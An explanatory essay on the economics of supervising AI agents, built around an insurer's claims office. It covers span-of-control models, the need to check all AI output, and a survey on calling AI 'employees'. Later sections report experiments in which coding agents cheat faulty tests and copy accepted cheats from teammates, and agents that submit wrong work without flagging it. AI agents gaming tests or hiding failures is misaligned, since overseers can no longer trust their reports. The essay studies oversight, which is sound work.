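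## How many human supervisors AI labour needs, and who gains

An insurer that lets AI settle claims without approval still needs people for the claims the AI can't settle. Ide and Talamàs use an economic model to work out how many people that takes, and whose wages rise or fall when firms start to use AI.

### Workers who ask for help

The model builds on a theory of management that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000. Every job contains a problem whose difficulty is a random number between 0 and 1. A person with knowledge z can solve any problem up to difficulty z, and so solves a share z of all problems alone. Nobody can tell how hard a problem is before trying it.

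A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, who acts as a supervisor. Each request takes h units of the supervisor's time, whether or not the supervisor knows the answer. One unit is the time a worker spends on one job. Since a worker asks for help on a share 1 − z of jobs, a fully occupied supervisor can handle

n = 1/(h(1 − z))

workers. This is the supervisor's span of control.

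Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same knowledge. Autonomous AI can do jobs itself and advise people. Non-autonomous AI can only advise, so it is a tool AI.

In the claims office, an AI employee settles fifty claims in a forty-hour week, or one every 48 minutes. The insurer's fifty offices receive 50,000 claims a week, enough to occupy 1,000 AI employees. The first row of the table uses values from Ide and Talamàs's illustrations, and the other two rows use invented values.

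| Supervisor's time per request | Share of claims the AI settles alone | AI workers per supervisor | Supervisors for 50,000 claims a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes (h = 0.5) | 42.5% | 3.5 | 288 |
| 2.4 minutes (h = 0.05) | 90% | 200 | 5 |
| 2.4 minutes (h = 0.05) | 95% | 400 | 2.5 |

Raising the share of work the AI handles alone from 90% to 95% halves the number of requests, and so the number of supervisors. But quicker answers account for most of the difference between the first two rows. They multiply the span by ten, while the better AI multiplies it by about six. An insurer could therefore gain a lot from an AI that sends the director a clear question and the two relevant pages of the file, even if it settles no more claims alone.

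The number of agents per person can be misleading, because AI agents often work much faster than people. If each agent settled claims ten times as fast, a supervisor could oversee only 20 agents instead of 200, but the number of claims per supervisor would stay the same.

### Who gains from AI workers and from AI advisers

Ide and Talamàs assume there is enough computing power to give everyone as much AI help as they can use, with some left over. Autonomous agents can use the leftover computing power to do jobs alone, so the rent for an agent equals the value of the share z of jobs it completes that way. If AI can only advise, the leftover computing power goes unused and competition drives the price of advice to zero.

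This explains why output is higher with autonomous AI and helps explain who gains. People with the least knowledge do best with AI advisers, which give them free help and don't compete with them for routine jobs. People with the most knowledge do best with autonomous AI, which gives them cheap workers to supervise. AI advisers can't do routine work for them and may compete with them at answering questions.

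The next table gives wages calculated from Ide and Talamàs's equations, with h = 0.5 and every level of knowledge equally common among people. A wage of 1 equals the value of one completed job.

| AI available | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.58 | 0.69 |
| Adviser that can solve 42.5% of problems | 0.43 | 1.56 | 0.70 |
| Autonomous AI that can solve 42.5% | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.76 |
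| Adviser that can solve 85% | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.87 |
| Autonomous AI that can solve 85% | 0.43 | 2.00 | 0.71 |

The weaker autonomous AI hurts the least knowledgeable people because the best supervisors switch to supervising AI, so human workers have to ask someone who knows less. With the stronger autonomous AI, workers can ask the AI itself, though they have to pay for its time.

The most knowledgeable person earns 2.00 with either autonomous AI. Answering a request takes half a unit of time (h = 0.5), so this person can answer two per unit, and each answer completes a job that would otherwise fail. A better AI needs help less often, so the person can supervise more agents, but the higher rent for each agent cancels the gain.

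With the stronger AI, people earn more on average when the AI advises them (0.87) than when it works autonomously (0.71). Total output is higher with autonomous agents, but the owners of the computing power receive the difference. With the weaker AI, average wages are higher when it works autonomously. On these numbers, a government that cared mainly about wages would have a reason to restrict autonomy only once AI had become quite capable.

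Ide and Talamàs use the model to reconcile two sets of evidence. In a customer support centre, an AI assistant that suggested replies helped less skilled staff a great deal and experienced staff very little, as the model predicts for an AI that gives advice. After ChatGPT appeared, job postings for office roles that require little knowledge fell, while postings for executives rose, as the model predicts for a weak autonomous AI. The second pattern is weaker evidence, because many other things affected hiring in those years.

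### Where the results could fail

Ide and Talamàs rule out unemployment by assuming that there are always more jobs than people and AI agents can do. In another version of their model, computing power exceeds the available jobs, and everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. The most knowledgeable people gain only if AI knows less than they do. If AI could solve every problem, they would lose too.

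Ide and Talamàs assume all AI has the same level of knowledge because they expect firms to rent computing power to run the best model available. They find that firms would use weaker models only if those models needed much less computing power, as the small models inside some agents do. They also limit firms to two layers, so a worker who gets no answer from one supervisor can't ask another.

A more serious problem is that the model puts all knowledge on one scale, so anyone who knows more than the AI can solve everything it can and more. Real AI agents have very uneven skills, and may fail on a handwritten receipt that a new clerk could read in seconds. If many of their failures are like this, firms could have fairly junior people supervise them, and the gains from supervising would be spread more widely than the model predicts.

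### When the AI does not know that it has failed

In the model, a worker who can't solve a problem knows it and asks for help. But AI agents often hand in wrong work as if it were finished, so the following calculation drops this assumption. It extends the model and does not come from Ide and Talamàs's paper.

Suppose a supervisor has to inspect every output, and each inspection takes 0.05 units, or 2.4 minutes. The span of control is then 1/0.05, or 20, whatever share of claims the AI gets right. The insurer needs 50 supervisors, one for each office, instead of five.

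If correcting each mistake takes another 0.05 units of time, the span is 1/(0.05 + 0.05(1 − z)), which is 18.2 for an AI that gets 90% of claims right and 19.0 for one that gets 95% right. Halving the number of mistakes now increases the span by about 5%, whereas it doubled the span in the original model.

The insurer might decide to answer requests for help and inspect nothing else. Suppose its AI gets 90% of claims right but recognises only half of its failures. It asks for help on 5% of claims, the same share as an AI that gets 95% right and recognises every failure. With either AI, one supervisor can apparently handle 400 agents, receiving 20 requests in the time it takes each agent to handle one claim. But the overconfident AI also settles 20 claims wrongly in that time without flagging them.

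Requests can therefore fall because the AI has improved or because it has become more overconfident. To find out which, the insurer has to inspect some of the claims on which the AI did not ask for help. Inspecting a random tenth of them would reduce the span from 400 to about 138. If inspection caught every mistake in those claims, each supervisor would find about 35 wrongly handled claims a week. That is enough to estimate the error rate, although nine tenths of the unreported mistakes would still get through.

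According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a crucial unknown is how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. The number will differ between fields and depend on how much a firm values reliability over cost.

### A firm that has to check everything

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, model a whole firm with compulsory checking. In one version, AI does the easier tasks. Junior workers check everything the AI produces, redo what is wrong and handle the remaining tasks, taking the hardest problems to senior experts. Juniors can check only work they could have done themselves, so they need enough knowledge to do every task the AI does.

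The firm responds by hiring fewer juniors with more knowledge. As AI takes on more tasks, the number of juniors per expert first falls and later rises. For example, with one set of costs from the paper and an invented AI error rate of 20%, a firm has 3.4 juniors per expert without AI, about 3.3 when AI does 40% of the tasks, and 6.5 when it does 80%. At 80%, the firm still needs 58% as much human working time as it did without AI, because people spend so much time checking and correcting the AI's work.

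This span counts human juniors per human expert, so it can't be compared with the 200 AI workers in the claims office. But in both calculations, a more capable AI saves much less labour if people have to check everything it does.

Xu and colleagues get the opposite result for entry-level skills when AI assists juniors instead of doing their tasks. Juniors can then solve harder problems, so the firm can hire people who know less. As in Ide and Talamàs's model, AI that assists is better for people with little knowledge than AI that does the work itself.

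### How well managers check an "AI employee"

All of these spans rest on the assumption that people notice the errors in work they inspect. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether people's ability to do so depends on what a firm calls its AI. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom worked at organisations that listed AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts.

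In the paper's example of such an agent, a finance department has an "AI employee" called Heath Ledger, with a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to orders and asks for missing documents, but a human manager has to approve each payment. The same software could do this work as a nameless tool.

Managers had 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. Everyone in the same field received the same documents, but Wiles and colleagues varied what they were told about who had drafted them. Some managers read that they themselves had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The rest read that the author was Alex, a human employee in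 the same position. Of the 857 managers who took part, 813 passed an attention check, and 713 of those had usable accuracy scores.

Across all managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to the main outcomes, and it had an effect only where AI agents were already on the organisation chart.

| Managers with AI agents already on the chart | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" | Relative change |
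|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 | −16% |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% | −19% |
| Asked for another review when asking could cost them | 50% | 72% | +44% |

The 16% fall was in an accuracy score that also penalises false alarms, though the paper describes it as a fall in error catching. The share of errors caught fell by slightly more. Managers also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system.

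Press accounts often leave out which group the effect occurred in. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, reports that people caught 18% fewer errors but does not mention that this applied only to managers with AI on the organisation chart. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, a July 2026 version of the paper still finds a drop of about 16%, and only in this group.

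Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers see a tool's mistakes as their own, as they would with a spreadsheet, and an employee's mistakes as someone else's. This can't be the whole explanation, because the human label should then have had the same effect, and managers told that Alex was human did not become less accurate or ask for more reviews. Managers can hold a person responsible through ordinary management, such as withholding a bonus or firing them, but they can't do this with an AI employee.

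Some of the additional requests for review may have been justified rather than attempts to pass on responsibility, although a second review still takes somebody's time. Managers gained lottery tickets for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost tickets if they had caught more. The managers who heard about an AI employee caught fewer errors, so requesting a review was more often the right choice for them, and their requests matched their performance better.

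The group with AI on the chart was probably only about 190 people, or some 60 for each label, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Firms also chose whether to put AI on the chart, and those that did were larger and more enthusiastic about AI. Wiles and colleagues checked whether firm size, the technology industry or daily use of AI produced the same pattern. None did, but some other difference between the firms could still explain the effect.

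The low accuracy under every label matters more than the label's effect to an insurer deciding how many supervisors it needs. Suppose the AI gets 10% of claims wrong and supervisors do as well as the managers with AI on the chart. After they had inspected every claim, 6.3% would still be wrong with the tool label and 7.0% with the employee label. Managers with more time and familiar documents would probably do better, but inspecting every claim clearly doesn't ensure that every error is corrected.

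The label has a larger effect on the span of control. The span falls from 20 to 13.3 if half of all claims need a second review that takes as long as the first, and to 11.6 if 72% do. An insurer can avoid that loss by calling the software a tool. If it calls the software an employee instead, Wiles and colleagues recommend naming a person who answers for each agent's work and setting minimum standards for checking it.

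Individual managers may also have good reasons to check too little. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, workers bear the burden of checking, while their institution judges the result by its own standards. Some workers therefore delegate too much and check less even when the AI improves, without being careless or biased. Xu and colleagues cite research by Bastani and Cachon showing that keeping people vigilant can become more expensive as AI errors become rarer. After seeing 300 correct claims, a supervisor has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

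### When many agents fail at once

Ide and Talamàs assume that each problem's difficulty is independent of the next one's. A supervisor with 200 agents then gets a fairly steady flow of about 20 requests in the time each agent needs for one claim. But if a new type of policy confuses every copy of the same model, all 200 may ask for help at once. Answering them takes 200 × 2.4 minutes, or eight hours, while agents wait. If the agents don't notice that the policy is unfamiliar, they will all settle the claims wrongly.

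In experiments on cheating, Vaid found that agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. He gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. He told them not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. He counted an agent as cheating if its code produced that wrong answer.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labelled accepted or rejected by an automatic check. The share that cheated was 4% when the record contained only honest work and 94% after agents saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

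The label mattered because agents treated acceptance as permission. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected, so they also seem to have copied it because it showed them a method that worked.

Other models reacted differently in another experiment. After seeing a single accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9% when they saw none. The rate for gpt-5.6-terra rose less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did in another study, so the ranking may depend on the task.

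Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one agent in each that always cheated, and showed every agent the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A supervisor has to act early to stop cheating from spreading. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12%, compared with 30% without them. A director who reviews a sample of last week's claims would find the cheating only after many agents had seen it.

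Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Cheating can therefore spread from one job to the next more easily among employee-like agents that remember their colleagues' work than among services that start each job afresh.

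All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claims offices have something similar in automatic rules that accept some bad work. If the payment system approves any repair bill with a photograph attached, and agents can read one another's closed files, one agent could attach an irrelevant photograph and others could copy it.

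### Whether AI can do the checking

An insurer could avoid much of the cost of human inspection by using AI to check AI's work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this creates false confidence because the worker and the checker miss the same errors. They argue that people's capacity to verify work, more than the supply of intelligence, will limit how much value an economy gets from autonomous agents.

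Vaid's results suggest that the warning applies to some mistakes more than others. In one experiment, an AI reviewer based on the same model as the workers approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The model could recognise cheating when reviewing programs, even though it often cheated when writing them. A reviewer like this could greatly increase the number of AI workers one person can supervise when faults are visible in the work. It would be less useful if the worker and the reviewer both misread the same policy clause.

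Firms may also buy too much AI relative to checking. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that pay for both, and whose agents' failures add to a risk that all firms share. If each firm has chosen the amounts that suit it best, moving a little money from AI capacity to checking makes society better off. Buying more checking without cutting AI capacity might not, because checking also uses resources. An insurer would do better with 180 well-supervised agents than with 200 that it can barely supervise, if the savings pay for enough extra checking.

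### Where the next supervisors come from

A supervisor needs to know what a good decision looks like, and people usually learn this by making many ordinary decisions first. If AI does the routine work, firms stop hiring the juniors who would have become experts through this practice. Catalini and colleagues call this loss of practice the "Missing Junior Loop". Ide and Talamàs don't address this problem because they take each person's knowledge as given.

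Xu and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that junior hiring has already fallen. In one, early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13% after 2022, while senior employment stayed stable or rose. In the other, firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9 to 10% within six quarters, mainly by hiring less. Neither study can show yet whether there will be too few experts later, because most of the people who would have become experts are still young.

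An insurer may need few trainees. Suppose it has 50 supervisors who each stay for 20 years, and new supervisors need five years of practice with ordinary claims. It has to replace two or three supervisors a year, so it needs about a dozen trainees at any time. AI could do the trainees' work more cheaply, so the insurer would have to treat their wages as a training cost. It could save that money by hiring supervisors whom other insurers had trained, but if every insurer did so, nobody would train new ones.

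Catalini and colleagues propose simulated practice as a partial solution. A trainee could settle hundreds of old claims whose outcomes the insurer already knows, including rare ones that might otherwise take years to come up. The insurer could also slip claims with deliberate mistakes into its supervisors' normal work. That would give supervisors a reason to stay alert and let the insurer measure what share of mistakes they catch, which it needs to know before deciding how many agents to assign to each supervisor.
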